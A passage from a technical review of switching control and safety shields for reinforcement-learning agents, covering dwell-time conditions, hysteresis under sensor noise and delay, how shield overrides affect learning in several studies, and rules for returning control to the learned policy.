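Rapid switching can do worse than wear out the brakes. Two controllers that each bring a system to rest can drive it further and further away when they alternate. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, give an example with a two-dimensional state and controllers they call *K*<sub>1</sub> and *K*<sub>2</sub>. Without disturbances, one step under *K*<sub>1</sub> multiplies the state by the first matrix below, and one step under *K*<sub>2</sub> multiplies it by the second:

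*K*<sub>1</sub>: [1.05, 0.5; −3.20, −1.53]

*K*<sub>2</sub>: [1.05, 0.5; −0.69, 0.22]

(The semicolon separates the two rows.) *K*<sub>1</sub> is stable, but its corrections start with a large swing. A system that starts at (1, 0) is a distance of 1 from the target at the origin. Its first step under *K*<sub>1</sub> takes it to (1.05, −3.20), a distance of 3.4. If *K*<sub>1</sub> stays in control, the distance then drops to 1.6 and 0.8 and keeps shrinking.

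If *K*<sub>2</sub> takes over straight after the swing, the distance falls only to 1.5, and the state points in a direction that *K*<sub>1</sub> will magnify again. The distance then grows by about 18% with each further pair of steps, to 1.8, then 2.1. After 100 steps it is several thousand times what it was at the start. Either controller would have brought the state back if it had stayed in control for long enough.

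A minimum hold prevents this. Nakamura and colleagues assume that every controller, running on its own from a state *x*<sub>0</sub>, satisfies

‖*x*<sub>*t*</sub>‖ ≤ κρ<sup>*t*</sup>‖*x*<sub>0</sub>‖ + β*W*,

where ‖*x*<sub>*t*</sub>‖ is the distance from the target after *t* steps. The constant κ, which is at least 1, limits how much the controller can magnify a deviation before reducing it. The constant ρ, which is between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the limit shrinks at each step. The last term allows for disturbances of size up to *W*, and β measures how strongly they affect the state.

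Suppose each controller must run for at least τ steps before the next switch. Leaving disturbances aside, the distance at the end of a turn is then at most κρ<sup>τ</sup> times the distance at the start. The turns shrink the deviation if κρ<sup>τ</sup> is less than 1, which is the same as

τ > log κ / log(1/ρ).

For κ = 4 and ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 13.2, so the minimum hold is 14 steps. The factor is 1.02 after 13 steps and 0.92 after 14.

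Meeting the condition only just gives a weak guarantee. With disturbances, the bound that Nakamura and colleagues prove for the distance includes the term

(κ / (1 − κρ<sup>τ</sup>) + 1) β*W*.

With a hold of 14 steps, this is about 48β*W*. Doubling the hold to 28 steps reduces it to about 6β*W*. A designer who wants the system to stay near its target, and not just within some finite distance of it, needs a hold much longer than the minimum.

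The condition can also require a longer hold than necessary. For *K*<sub>1</sub> and *K*<sub>2</sub>, the constants are κ = 5.2 and ρ = 0.78, which give a hold of seven steps. Yet if the two controllers alternate every two steps, the deviation shrinks by about 40% every four steps. The seven-step hold is longer because it covers every order and timing of switches, including ones that an adversary might pick.

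### What the dwell-time theorem leaves out for shields

The theorem requires both controllers to wait before handing over control. This doesn't work for a shield, because if the policy has to keep control for 14 steps after each handover, the shield can't brake during those steps, even if something enters the corridor. A hold like the one on the valve in Alshiekh and colleagues' water-tank example is safe only because the designer can bound what will happen during it.

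The safe alternative is to put the minimum hold on the fallback alone, so that the shield can still interrupt the policy at any moment. Guaranteeing stability through dwell time then leaves the policy less time in control. By the same inequality, a policy turn of *m* steps followed by a fallback turn of *n* steps multiplies the deviation by at most κ²ρ<sup>*m*+*n*</sup>. With κ = 4 and ρ = 0.9, the two turns together must last at least 27 steps to bring this bound below 1. If the shield may interrupt the policy after a single step, the fallback has to hold for 26, and its share of the time could reach 96%. This is a worst-case figure, and a real system might be stable with a much shorter hold.

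A second limitation is that both controllers must be stable around the same target, which is rarely proven for learned policies. A fallback that brakes has a different target, since it stops the robot instead of taking the linen to its ward. In the temperature example, the two modes settle at 90 and 74, so no hold time can make the machine settle at one temperature while it keeps switching between them. In such cases, the only remaining guarantee is a bound on how far the system strays, and a robot that shuttles back and forth in front of a trolley still satisfies it.

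Even where both controllers are stable, the designer may not know κ and ρ. The algorithm in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) estimates the minimum hold time from data while controlling a linear system whose dynamics are initially unknown. Its safety condition limits the expected squared size of the state at each switch to a fixed fraction of its value at the previous switch, plus an allowance for noise. One motivating example is a doctor who must give each treatment time to work before trying the next. Like the doctor, the algorithm can usually choose when to switch, whereas a shield has to switch when danger arises.

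Learning makes the condition stricter still. Eslami and Yu analyse a system that adjusts its own parameters while it switches between controllers. They limit the average rate of switching, which permits an occasional burst if quieter periods make up for it. The average time between switches must exceed

ln ν / (γ − *L*λ),

where γ is the rate at which each controller reduces a measure of error when the parameters are fixed, and ν is the largest factor by which a switch can increase that measure. The product *L*λ is the part of the decay that adaptation can use up. It is larger when the parameters change faster (λ) or when the measure is more sensitive to them (*L*). The faster the system learns, the less often it can afford to switch. If *L*λ reaches γ, the theorem gives no guarantee for any rate of switching.

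### What a maximum hold needs

A maximum hold on the fallback can break the lock-in that a low release threshold causes. In the temperature example with release below 73, if the fallback may keep control for at most ten steps, the machine settles into a cycle of ten fallback steps and two policy steps. The policy takes over each time at 74.7, and two steps later the temperature reaches 80.2 and the shield trips again. The fallback's share of steps drops from 100% to 83%.

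This works because the machine has cooled by the time the hold runs out, but the timer doesn't ensure that. Suppose that on a hot day the fallback can only keep the machine at 84.5. This is below the damaging limit of 85, so the machine is safe while the fallback stays in control. If the shield trips at around 80, the machine is at just over 84 after ten steps of idling. Control then returns to the policy, and the next step takes the temperature past 85.

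A maximum hold is therefore safe only if the shield checks safety again at the moment of release. It must apply the usual Simplex test, which checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after the policy's current action. For the machine, this means the policy may take over only at or below 83.75 degrees. On the hot day the check fails, so the fallback stays in control. The machine remains safe but locked in, because no timing rule can safely return control to the policy when all of the policy's available actions are unsafe.

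The check also has to cover the whole time until the shield can next intervene. If the shield must leave the policy in control for several steps, predicting one step ahead isn't enough. From 74.7 degrees, the policy could run for five steps and reach 84.97, but a sixth step would take it to nearly 86.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use a check on the state in place of a fixed hold. They designed a Simplex architecture for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. When the fallback is in control, the decision module computes *V*, a measure of the robot's error in position and heading that grows with the square of the error. It returns control once

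*V* ≤ α*c*.

*c* marks the edge of a region in which the designers have verified that the fallback reduces errors, and α, a number between 0 and 1, provides the hysteresis. Because *V* is quadratic, α = 0.25 means the robot has to get halfway from the edge to the centre.

This design also deals with release thresholds that the fallback can't reach. Before deployment, Jäger and colleagues divide the possible states into cells and compute where the fallback would take the robot from each one. A cell counts as recoverable only if every path from it stays within the safety limit and enters the verified region. During operation, the decision module allows a policy action only if it leads to a recoverable state. So as long as the model is right, the fallback will always bring the robot back to the point of release. The machine with a release threshold of 73 would have failed this test at the design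 stage.

The same computation also gives the longest time recovery can take, which seems a better basis for a maximum hold than a round number. If the fallback is still in control after that time, the model must be wrong somewhere, so the system should call an operator rather than return control to the agent.

In the pseudocode for the complete controller, the first policy action after release skips the one-step prediction that every later policy action has to pass. Safety at that step depends on how much margin α provides. Running the prediction there too would add little computation time, since the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst.

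A maximum hold with a proper check guarantees that control returns to the policy whenever that is safe. The policy may still choose poor actions, so the linen robot would remain stuck in front of the trolley even with this guarantee.

### How noise and delay restrict the band

Measurement errors are the usual cause of chattering at a single threshold. *Stability and stabilization*, a paper on controllers whose commands jump at a boundary, explains that an error can put the measured state on the opposite side of the boundary from the true one. The controller then pushes the wrong way, and the system may oscillate around the boundary. A common remedy is a dead zone, where the controller takes no action. Hysteresis instead keeps the previous decision while the state is within a band around the threshold. It prevented chattering under random measurement noise in the simulations of *Hybrid Kinematic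 Control for Rigid Body Pose Stabilization using Dual Quaternions* (2017).

How wide must the band be? Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, prove a simple bound. Their report is about AI agents that switch between ways of organising their work, but the argument applies to any two-threshold rule. Suppose the measured signal is never more than *e* away from the true one. If the measured signal is at the trip threshold, the true signal may be *e* lower. If the measured signal is at the release threshold, the true one may be *e* higher. Between a trip and the next release, the true signal therefore has to change by at least *w* − 2*e*, where *w* is the width of the band. If it changes by at most *v* per step, the number of steps between the two switches is at least

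(*w* − 2*e*) / *v*, rounded up.

If the width of the hysteresis band, *w*, is more than twice the maximum measurement error, *e*, noise alone can't cause repeated switching. Without a band, noise can cause a switch at every step, for example when the true signal sits exactly on the threshold and the errors alternate between high and low.

With sensor errors of up to half a degree, the 4-degree band in the temperature example guarantees only one step between switches instead of two. To restore the two-step guarantee, the band must be wider than 4.2 degrees. Normally distributed noise has no largest error, so for a real sensor the designer must pick a value of *e* that errors rarely exceed and accept an occasional extra switch.

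Wong and colleagues point out that a band that is too wide delays the reaction to a genuine change. For a shield, noise also sets a minimum width. If sensor readings can be wrong by up to *e* degrees in either direction, the band has to be wider than 2*e*. If the sensor reads *e* degrees too high throughout, a machine idling at 74 degrees gives a reading of 74 + *e*, and release is certain only if the release threshold is above that value. The trip threshold must therefore be more than 3*e* above the fallback's resting temperature. With a trip threshold of 80 degrees, this is possible only if *e* is below 2 degrees. With larger errors, the designer has to accept either switching caused by noise or the risk that a biased sensor causes lock-in.

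A delay in the fallback leaves less margin below the 85-degree limit. From just under 80 degrees, successive policy steps take the machine to 82.0, 83.6, 84.9 and 85.9. The machine stays below 85 if the fallback takes effect one or two steps late, but not if it takes effect three steps late, in which case the designer has to lower the trip threshold to about 77.8.

Delay also lengthens the holds that stability requires. In the dwell-time condition of Eslami and Yu, a delay of *d* seconds reduces the decay rate from γ to γ − *bd*, where *b* measures the system's sensitivity to delay. Their simulated example has γ = 0.609, ν = 2.2 and *b* = 2.5. Without delay or adaptation, the average time between switches must exceed 1.3 seconds. A delay of 0.1 seconds raises this minimum to 2.2 seconds, and 0.2 seconds raises it to 7.2 seconds. If the delay exceeds about 0.24 seconds, no dwell time satisfies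 the condition.

In Eslami and Yu's simulations, the limit of stability moved in this direction as the delay grew. The exact match is less certain, because for zero delay they place the simulated boundary near 1.2 seconds in the text and near 1.35 seconds in a figure caption, on either side of the predicted 1.3. They also estimated the constants from the eigenvalues of the two controllers' matrices, without proving that the constants satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

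In a system with both noise and delay, there may be no release threshold that both prevents switching caused by noise and ensures that the policy gets control back. Suppose a three-step delay forces the trip threshold down to 77.8 degrees, only 3.8 degrees above the temperature at which the idling machine settles. With sensor errors of 1.3 degrees, no release threshold can then meet both requirements.

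## Simulated training: what an agent learns when a shield keeps overriding it

Timing rules don't change the policy, but training can. A linen robot might learn to steer round parked trolleys, which would end the lock-in. Or it might still propose blocked moves after training and depend on the shield to replace them. Researchers have studied both outcomes in simulation, where they can switch a shield on or off and repeat the training from scratch.

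### What one blocked move teaches

A common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well afterwards. After each step it moves that estimate part of the way towards

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, ·).

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in *s′*. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

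Suppose the linen robot has stopped in front of the parked trolley, it loses one point per step, and γ is 0.9. Its estimate for "forward" is 5, learned in empty corridors, and its estimate for "sidestep" is 2, which is correct. The policy proposes "forward", the shield substitutes "stop", and the robot loses a point and stays where it is.

If the algorithm records this as the result of "stop", the action that the robot executed, its estimate for "stop" settles at −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. The estimate for "forward" stays at 5 because the algorithm never records a result for it, so the robot keeps proposing "forward" indefinitely. Occasional random sidesteps wouldn't change this, since 2 is still less than 5. The 3.5 is also wrong, because it includes the value of a forward move that the shield will never allow.

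If the algorithm records the same result under "forward", the estimate for "forward" falls. When each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that result, it drops below 2 after 23 overrides and the robot tries the sidestep. If the algorithm instead gives "forward" a flat penalty of −10, the robot tries the sidestep after three overrides.

None of these records shows a collision. The robot can learn that the shield blocks a move without learning what the move would have done, which matters if someone later removes the shield.

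### Which action to record

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from an action regardless of what chose it, as long as the record correctly describes how the environment responded. "Stopping here lost a point" is such a record, which supports the advice in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* to tie the reward to the executed action. But the example shows that the algorithm also needs either a record for the blocked proposal or a rule that excludes blocked actions when it picks the best one.

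On-policy methods need data from the policy that they are improving. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used one, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. It weights each record by the ratio

π<sub>new</sub>(*a* | *s*) / π<sub>old</sub>(*a* | *s*),

the probability that the updated policy gives the recorded action, divided by the probability that the policy gave it when acting. The method assumes that the old policy really did draw the recorded action with that probability.

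*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for recording the action the agent proposed. The agent protects a simulated water treatment plant by shuffling its network addresses so that attackers can't map the network. A shield cancels any shuffle that a learned model of the plant predicts would push a water level or the acidity out of bounds. The fallback keeps the current addresses for another interval. To the agent, the shield is part of the environment. When the policy samples a shuffle and the shield cancels it, the environment leaves the addresses unchanged and returns a penalty. Storing the sampled action, its probability and the penalty therefore keeps PPO's ratio valid. Storing the fallback with the penalty, the paper argues, teaches the agent that the safe default is bad.

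Suppose the linen robot's policy picks "forward" 98% of the time and "stop" and "sidestep" 1% each, using the usual softmax formula to turn preference scores into probabilities. A penalised record of "stop" lowers the score of "stop" and raises the other two scores in proportion to their current probabilities. "Forward", the blocked move, gains 98 times as much as "sidestep", so the robot becomes more likely to propose it.

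The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Recording the fallback action with its own reward and no penalty is sound for Q-learning. For PPO, even that record is misleading, because "stop" would make up about 99% of the data although the policy picks it only 1% of the time. This mismatch doesn't occur if the shield removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, because the chosen action is then the one executed.

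Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, store both the blocked proposal, with a large penalty and no next state, and the executed action, with its real outcome. This suits their learner, which trains on a buffer of old experience, but the record of the executed action would cause problems in PPO.

A penalty should also depend on something the agent can influence. In the water plant, the fallback takes over whenever the sensor readings and the plant model fail a consistency check, whatever the agent proposed. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues store nothing in that case, because the penalty would only add noise.

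In the water plant, the shielded agent caused no safety violations in a million training steps. An unshielded agent with the same settings caused up to 12 per episode at first and two or three later. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues also estimate that the shield rejects about 10% of the trained agent's proposals, which would be its fallback share. They infer this from the reward instead of counting rejections. The agent averaged 2.1 points per step, compared with 3.5 if the shield never intervened. The 10% follows if every rejection carries a 10-point penalty. Rejections for slow installation carry only a 5-point penalty, and if all rejections were of that kind, the share would be 16%.

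### Feedback on blocked moves in Snake

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested whether telling the agent about blocked actions helps, using a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake tries to eat its own apples first or cut the other one off. While a snake travels down a corridor, a probabilistic shield assesses each option at the next crossing and blocks those whose risk of a collision within a set number of steps exceeds a threshold λ. If every option is too risky, the shield allows the safest.

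In the first experiment, with a simple learner and a 15-step lookahead, the shielded agent never lost a training game through a collision. It then won 96 of 100 test games, while an agent trained without a shield won 54.

The later experiments used a neural network and added what Könighofer and colleagues call an informed shield. This shield gives the agent a reward of −100 for each action it blocks, whether or not the agent would have picked it. The table gives the results for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks. Each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

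| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on | Average reward, shield off | Average reward, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.1 | 96.0 |
| Shield without feedback, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 | 39.1 | 93.3 |
| Shield with feedback, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 919 | 60.3 | 97.5 |
| Shield with feedback, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 925 | 45.1 | 96.9 |

With the shield off, the agent trained without one clearly performed best. The agent trained behind a shield without feedback won 172 fewer times, and adding feedback at the same threshold recovered 78 of those wins. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that feedback didn't recover the rest because the agent received penalties for moves that might lead to a crash several steps later, but not for moves that led straight into one, which makes it harder to learn what the danger is.

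With the shield on, all four policies did about equally well, and the gap between 906 and 925 wins could easily be chance. So depending on the shield did no visible harm while it stayed in place, and during training every shielded agent earned more reward than the unshielded one. One drawback of strictness was that at λ = 0.01 the shield kept the agent away from apples that carried even a slight risk, which gave the other snake time to finish first.

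The study reports rewards, wins and collisions, but not how often the shield blocked the move the policy preferred. Two policies with 900 wins each might depend on the shield to very different degrees. Snake is also a poor test for lock-in, because the snake never stops moving.

### Taking the shield away gradually

Some shields are useful only at the start of training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studies six grid worlds, such as a maze with hidden traps, in which the agent can't see its exact state. The shield tracks every state the agent might be in and removes any action that could lead to disaster or to a dead end.

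In these worlds the main reward comes only at the end, so an agent that crashes early learns very little. In the maze, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. Shielded agents therefore saw the reward far more often, and they generally learned faster. In Evade, the agent has to reach an escape door before a faster robot catches it. The benefit was smaller there, and the shield often restricted nothing. A random agent reached the door about 1% of the time without the shield and 8% with it.

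Carr and colleagues then switched the shield off after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. In one version they removed it at once. In the other they applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, so the agent began to experience the results of unsafe actions while the shield still blocked most of them. Averaged over the six worlds, agents that never had a shield violated the safety rule in 3,153 training episodes. Abrupt removal led to 1,867 violations (47% of the remaining episodes), and gradual removal led to 27.

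A fading shield still blocks some actions, which explains part of that difference. But the gap was just as clear after training, when the counts were 1,023 for agents that never had a shield, 502 after abrupt removal and 5 after gradual removal.

This looks like the opposite of the Snake result, where policies trained with a shield crashed more often without it than policies that had never had one. The results probably differ because the Snake policies had no practice without the shield before the test, while these agents had up to 4,000 further episodes to learn from their mistakes. The rewards also differ, since a snake finds apples often and can learn the game without a shield, but an unshielded agent in a maze may hardly ever reach the exit.

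Carr and colleagues report reward and violations, but not how often the shield restricted the agent. They describe one agent, apparently trained without a shield, that learned to wait in a corner that patrolling robots never visited instead of heading for the goal. The agent lost 1 point for each step and 1,000 for being captured, and gained 1,000 for reaching the goal. Its average reward was −100, from standing still for all 100 steps of an episode, while the best policy would have earned 991. A heavy enough penalty for failure can therefore make an agent stand still, so a standstill doesn't prove that a shield is at fault.

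### Adding the shield only after training

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compares agents that trained with a shield, called pre-shielding, with agents that got one only at deployment, called post-shielding. In this paper, the terms refer to whether the agent trained with the shield, not to the order of policy and shield within a step. The five test cases combine continuous motion with sudden changes, and include a bouncing ball, a car following another car, and an industrial oil pump.

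In general, the agents that had trained with the shield did better. The clearest figures come from the car, which has to follow the one in front as closely as possible without hitting it. When the shield was added after training and picked at random among the safe actions, the average cost was 11,371. For an agent that had trained with the shield, it was 6,912, or 39% lower. This agent had learned the best way to drive within the shield's limits, whereas the shield kept interrupting the driving style the other agent had learned.

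Brorholt and colleagues tried three ways of choosing substitute actions for the agent that got its shield late, and none came close to the benefit of training with the shield. Choosing safe actions to minimise cost lowered the cost by 5% but raised the number of interventions from 13.5 to 17.4. Minimising interventions reduced them to 11.4 but raised the cost by 4%, giving the highest cost of the three. Following the agent's own ranking of the safe actions made both cost and interventions slightly worse. (The paper prints the change in cost as −1.1%, but its own figures give +1.1%.)

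The agent that trained with the shield has no matching intervention count, because it chose only from safe actions and the shield had nothing to replace. The two arrangements can therefore be compared by cost but not by number of interventions.

In Snake, by contrast, adding the shield late made no clear difference. A snake that loses one corridor at a crossing often has another that is nearly as good. In the car task, the shield may force the car to brake or even reverse, opening a gap that the car then has to close.

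### When the fallback keeps pushing the agent back

Banerjee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that overrides can hold back learning. They started from model predictive shielding, which uses the simulated version of the Simplex check. The method's backup controller has no information about the task, so it brakes or retreats even when a safe way forward exists.

In the hardest tests, an agent has to pass through openings in two rotating circular walls to reach a goal at the centre. When agents under the older method tried to enter the first opening, the backup pushed them back out. Most still couldn't get past the first wall by the end of training. In many of the tests, the number of overrides rose as training went on. The agents explored less and headed more directly for the goal, so they kept running into the same obstacle. This is the same loop as the agent shuttling between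 cells A and B, except that training made it worse.

The new method keeps the safety check but tries a planner before the backup. The planner searches for a short sequence of actions that keeps every state recoverable and earns as much reward as possible, including the policy's estimate of future reward after the sequence ends. The agent carries out only the first action, then plans again. If the planner finds nothing, the task-blind backup takes over. The agent can therefore get through the gap during an override, and the successful moves go into its training data.

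For an agent that could accelerate in any direction, overrides on the thick-walled version of the task fell from 239.8 to 24.2 per episode, and the average return rose from −0.9 to 13.0. The gain was much smaller for a two-wheeled agent among moving obstacles, where overrides fell from 144.9 to 105.2 and the return rose from 6.3 to 7.4. With a single rotating wall, both methods led to few overrides and almost the same return.

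Banerjee and colleagues report that the new method made 76% fewer shield calls than the older one and earned 29% higher returns. The 76% matches the averages in their results for the eight tasks with moving objects (21.3 calls per episode against 90.4), although the text gives 24.7 and 124.1. The 29% seems to understate the gain. Averaged over all 13 tasks, the new method's return was 21.3 and the older method's was 15.1, which is a 41% increase. The 29% probably comes from dividing the difference by the new method's return instead of the older method's.

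Shield calls per episode are close to a fallback share, but converting them would require the length of each episode. An agent that never reaches the goal also has longer episodes, which give it more chances to trigger the shield. An agent can also have a low count without learning the task. In one task with a fixed obstacle, agents under the older shield averaged no calls but earned an average reward of only −1.8, compared with 20.2 under the new method. The agents under the older shield may have learned to avoid both the obstacle and the goal.

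Even the older shield helped when the task was hard. In all eight tasks with moving objects, agents trained with it earned higher returns than agents trained with any of the three unshielded methods. No unshielded method had a positive return in any of these tasks, because collision penalties had taught the agents to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

The planner also has drawbacks. It needs an exact model of a deterministic environment, and it took 0.4 seconds per step when the shield triggered. It also depends on the policy's estimates, which are poor early in training. One agent got through the first wall and then spent much of the episode stuck at the second. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited search, the expected loss from the planner's choices shrinks in proportion to γ<sup>*n*</sup>, where γ is the discount factor and *n* is the number of steps the planner looks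 ahead. They used *n* = 5. With a typical γ of 0.99, γ<sup>5</sup> is still 0.95, so the experiments are better evidence for a five-step planner than the theorem is.

### A shield that learns alongside the agent

All these shields had a model of the danger before training began. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies a shield that is given the possible events but not their probabilities. It estimates them from the agent's experience and recalculates what to allow every 1,000 episodes. This creates a new way to get stuck, because if the shield blocks a region, the agent never collects the data that might show the region is safe.

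This probabilistic shield normally allows an action if the risk of a violation over the next 100 steps is at most 5%, assuming the worst probabilities that fit the data. If no action qualifies, it allows every action whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. Brorholt and colleagues call this second rule a fallback and plot how often the shield used it in each episode, averaged over 100 training runs. The policy still chooses among the permitted actions, so the rule isn't a fallback controller.

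For the first 1,000 episodes, this cautious shield used the second rule most of the time, because without data every action looked dangerous. After one or two updates, it mostly used the normal rule in four of the five test worlds. In the fifth, where an aircraft must avoid another that changes altitude at random, it kept using the second rule for much longer. Frequent use of the second rule can still leave the agent with plenty of freedom, because the rule permits every action when all of them look equally dangerous. In three of the worlds, rewards fell after the first update, when the set of permitted actions changed sharply, and then recovered as the policy adapted.

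Shielding greatly reduced violations in a world where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. Without a shield, the final policy earned 30.4 but ended 99.2% of episodes in a violation. With a shield given the true probabilities, violations fell to 4.5% of episodes and the policy earned 19.9. The learning shield was about as safe, with violations in roughly 4% of episodes, but the policy earned only 8.3 because the shield did not have the probabilities in advance.

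In another simulated world, an agent has to walk round a predator to reach a goal. When the shield used estimated probabilities as if they were exact, the agent almost never left the area around its starting point in 10,000 episodes. With shields that accounted for uncertainty in the estimates, the agent did reach the goal, but only along a few narrow paths. Updating the shield more often could also lower the final reward, which was −10.7 with updates every 250 episodes and 5.3 with updates every 1,000. This may be because early estimates, which rest on little data, ruled out good routes too soon. In a world full of sinkholes, however, updating every 500 episodes gave the best result.

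Brorholt and colleagues let the agent's random exploratory actions ignore the shield, so that the agent wouldn't settle on the first route the shield accepted. When they limited these actions to ones the shield permitted, the agent eventually stopped exploring, and in the predator and gravity worlds it missed better routes. The extra exploration makes training somewhat less safe. One action in 20 was random, so in an episode of 100 steps the agent took about five actions that the shield hadn't checked.

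## Tests of rules for handing control back to the policy

Even a policy trained behind a shield will sometimes trip it after deployment, so some rule has to determine when the policy may act again. Under the oldest rule, used in early Simplex designs, the advanced controller stayed disabled after one unsafe command until someone re-enabled it by hand, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) recount in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a more elaborate lockout. During normal operation, the decision logic stores a short sequence of commands that would bring the system back to a safe region. After a fault, it executes that sequence and from then on applies only the backup's commands.

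### When one failure should be enough

Latching makes most sense when a trip means that the controller has failed. Suppose a software fault makes an aircraft's controller push the nose further from level at every step. The fallback can level the aircraft but can't repair the software, so the divergence starts again as soon as control returns. Each return is also another chance for the shield's own checks to fail. If each return has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 returns is 63%. An engineer should therefore inspect a controller like this before it is used again.

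The case for latching is much weaker if the situation caused the trip and has since passed, as when the nurse steps out in front of the linen robot and walks away. It is weaker still if the fallback is only safe for a while. An artificial pancreas delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, and its strongest safety measure is to switch off the insulin pump. This keeps blood sugar from falling dangerously low, but if a latch kept the pump off for good, blood sugar would climb dangerously high.

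### Neural Simplex: return control, but retrain first

Phan and colleagues found two gaps in the Simplex tradition. Designers had little guidance on when to return control, and nothing corrected the overridden controller in the meantime, so it was likely to repeat its mistake. Their design fills both gaps. The shield takes over when the policy's next action fails the usual Simplex test. While the fallback is in control, the policy keeps proposing actions, and a learning algorithm uses these unexecuted proposals to retrain it.

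They propose two conditions for return. In the lookahead version, the decision module simulates the policy for *T* steps and returns control only if the policy wouldn't trip the shield in that time. In the distance version, it returns control once the state is far enough from any state where the policy would trip. (The general formula in the paper uses the largest distance to such states, but the rule only makes sense with the smallest.)

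Phan and colleagues tested the distance version on a simulated rover, a disc 20 centimetres across that has to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. The fallback brakes to a stop, turns to a random safe heading and drives that way. The policy regains control when the nearest obstacle is at least

*m* *v*<sub>max</sub> d*t* + *d*<sub>safe</sub> + *d*<sub>brake</sub> + ε

away. The first term is the distance that the rover can cover in *m* time steps at top speed. The others are the required clearance, the braking distance from top speed and an allowance for gaps between the sensors. With the values in the paper, this is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81 metres. At top speed the shield trips at 0.41 metres, so the band is 0.4 metres wide and the policy is sure of at least four steps before the next trip.

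By the same figures, this rule could cause lock-in in a corridor 1.5 metres wide, where the rover has at most 0.65 metres of clearance on either side. A policy could drive down the middle at full speed without tripping the shield. If it tripped the shield once, the clearance would stay below 0.81 metres for the length of the corridor, and the fallback would steer the rover in random directions until it happened to leave.

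The shield tripped in only 456 of 10,000 simulated runs, but in those runs the fallback was in control for an average of 156 steps, or almost 16 seconds (70,974 steps in total). If these runs had the same 500-step limit as the paper's later tests, the fallback was in control for at least 31% of their steps.

The learning algorithm also updated the policy once at each of the 70,974 steps. It simulated the result of the policy's proposed action, subtracting 20,000 points if the action would trip the shield and adding 10,000 for reaching the target. It never used the fallback's actions as examples, because the policy might then learn to imitate them. Phan and colleagues tested the policy without its shield from 1,000 starting points, before retraining and at three stages of it.

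| Updates | Runs with an action that would trip the shield | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further samples of ordinary training, presumably because the updates concentrated on places where the policy had gone wrong. The improvement wasn't quite steady, though the paper describes it that way. Halfway through, the policy made fewer dangerous proposals but timed out more often, so wandering had replaced some of the dangerous behaviour.

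In the artificial pancreas test, the fallback switched the pump off and the lookahead was ten steps. Phan and colleagues deliberately used a badly trained policy. The shield tripped in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Tested alone, the original policy reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. Phan and colleagues attribute the improvement to 61 updates. That number is hard to reconcile with the 250 runs in which the fallback took over, since each step under the fallback should have produced at least one update.

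A third test used a simulated inverted pendulum to examine which actions the policy should learn from. Policies trained on the fallback's substitute actions lasted about 15 of 500 steps on their own before making an unrecoverable move, while those trained on their own rejected actions, with a penalty, lasted all 500 in every run. This agrees with the linen robot example, where an algorithm that never recorded a result for "forward" kept proposing it.

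These before-and-after comparisons all test the retrained policy by itself. They are good evidence for retraining, but they don't compare the return rule with a latch or a single threshold. Phan and colleagues do report that the exact lookahead or distance made little difference to how the system behaved.

Retraining matters most with the lookahead condition. If the linen robot is in front of the trolley with a fallback that only brakes, a policy that would drive forward triggers the shield in simulation, so the real policy does not regain control. The rule thus replaces repeated braking with a stop that only a change in the policy, the fallback or the surroundings can end.

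Other tests are stricter or looser than lookahead. Phan and colleagues mention an earlier test that returns control only if the system would stay safe for the next two steps whatever the controller did. This test returns control later than lookahead does because it has to allow for commands that the policy would never give. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a looser test. The policy acts in every state from which the backup could recover with high probability, and the backup acts in all others. The rule has no memory, so it keeps the policy out no longer than the estimate of recoverability requires, but it does not prevent chattering at the edge of the recoverable states. The permitted risks also add up. At 0.01% per step, the rule guarantees only that the total risk over a 500-step run is at most 5%.

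### A deadline for recovery

Some controllers must briefly worsen a system's state before they can improve it. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, studies a simulated spacecraft whose actuators can fail, for instance by pushing in the opposite direction to the command. A learned controller infers the fault from how the spacecraft responds and adjusts to it. It recovered from 97.8% of these reversal faults and 94.4% of faults that changed an actuator's strength. A conventional controller that ignored faults recovered from none, and the best classical adaptive method recovered from 55% of the strength faults.

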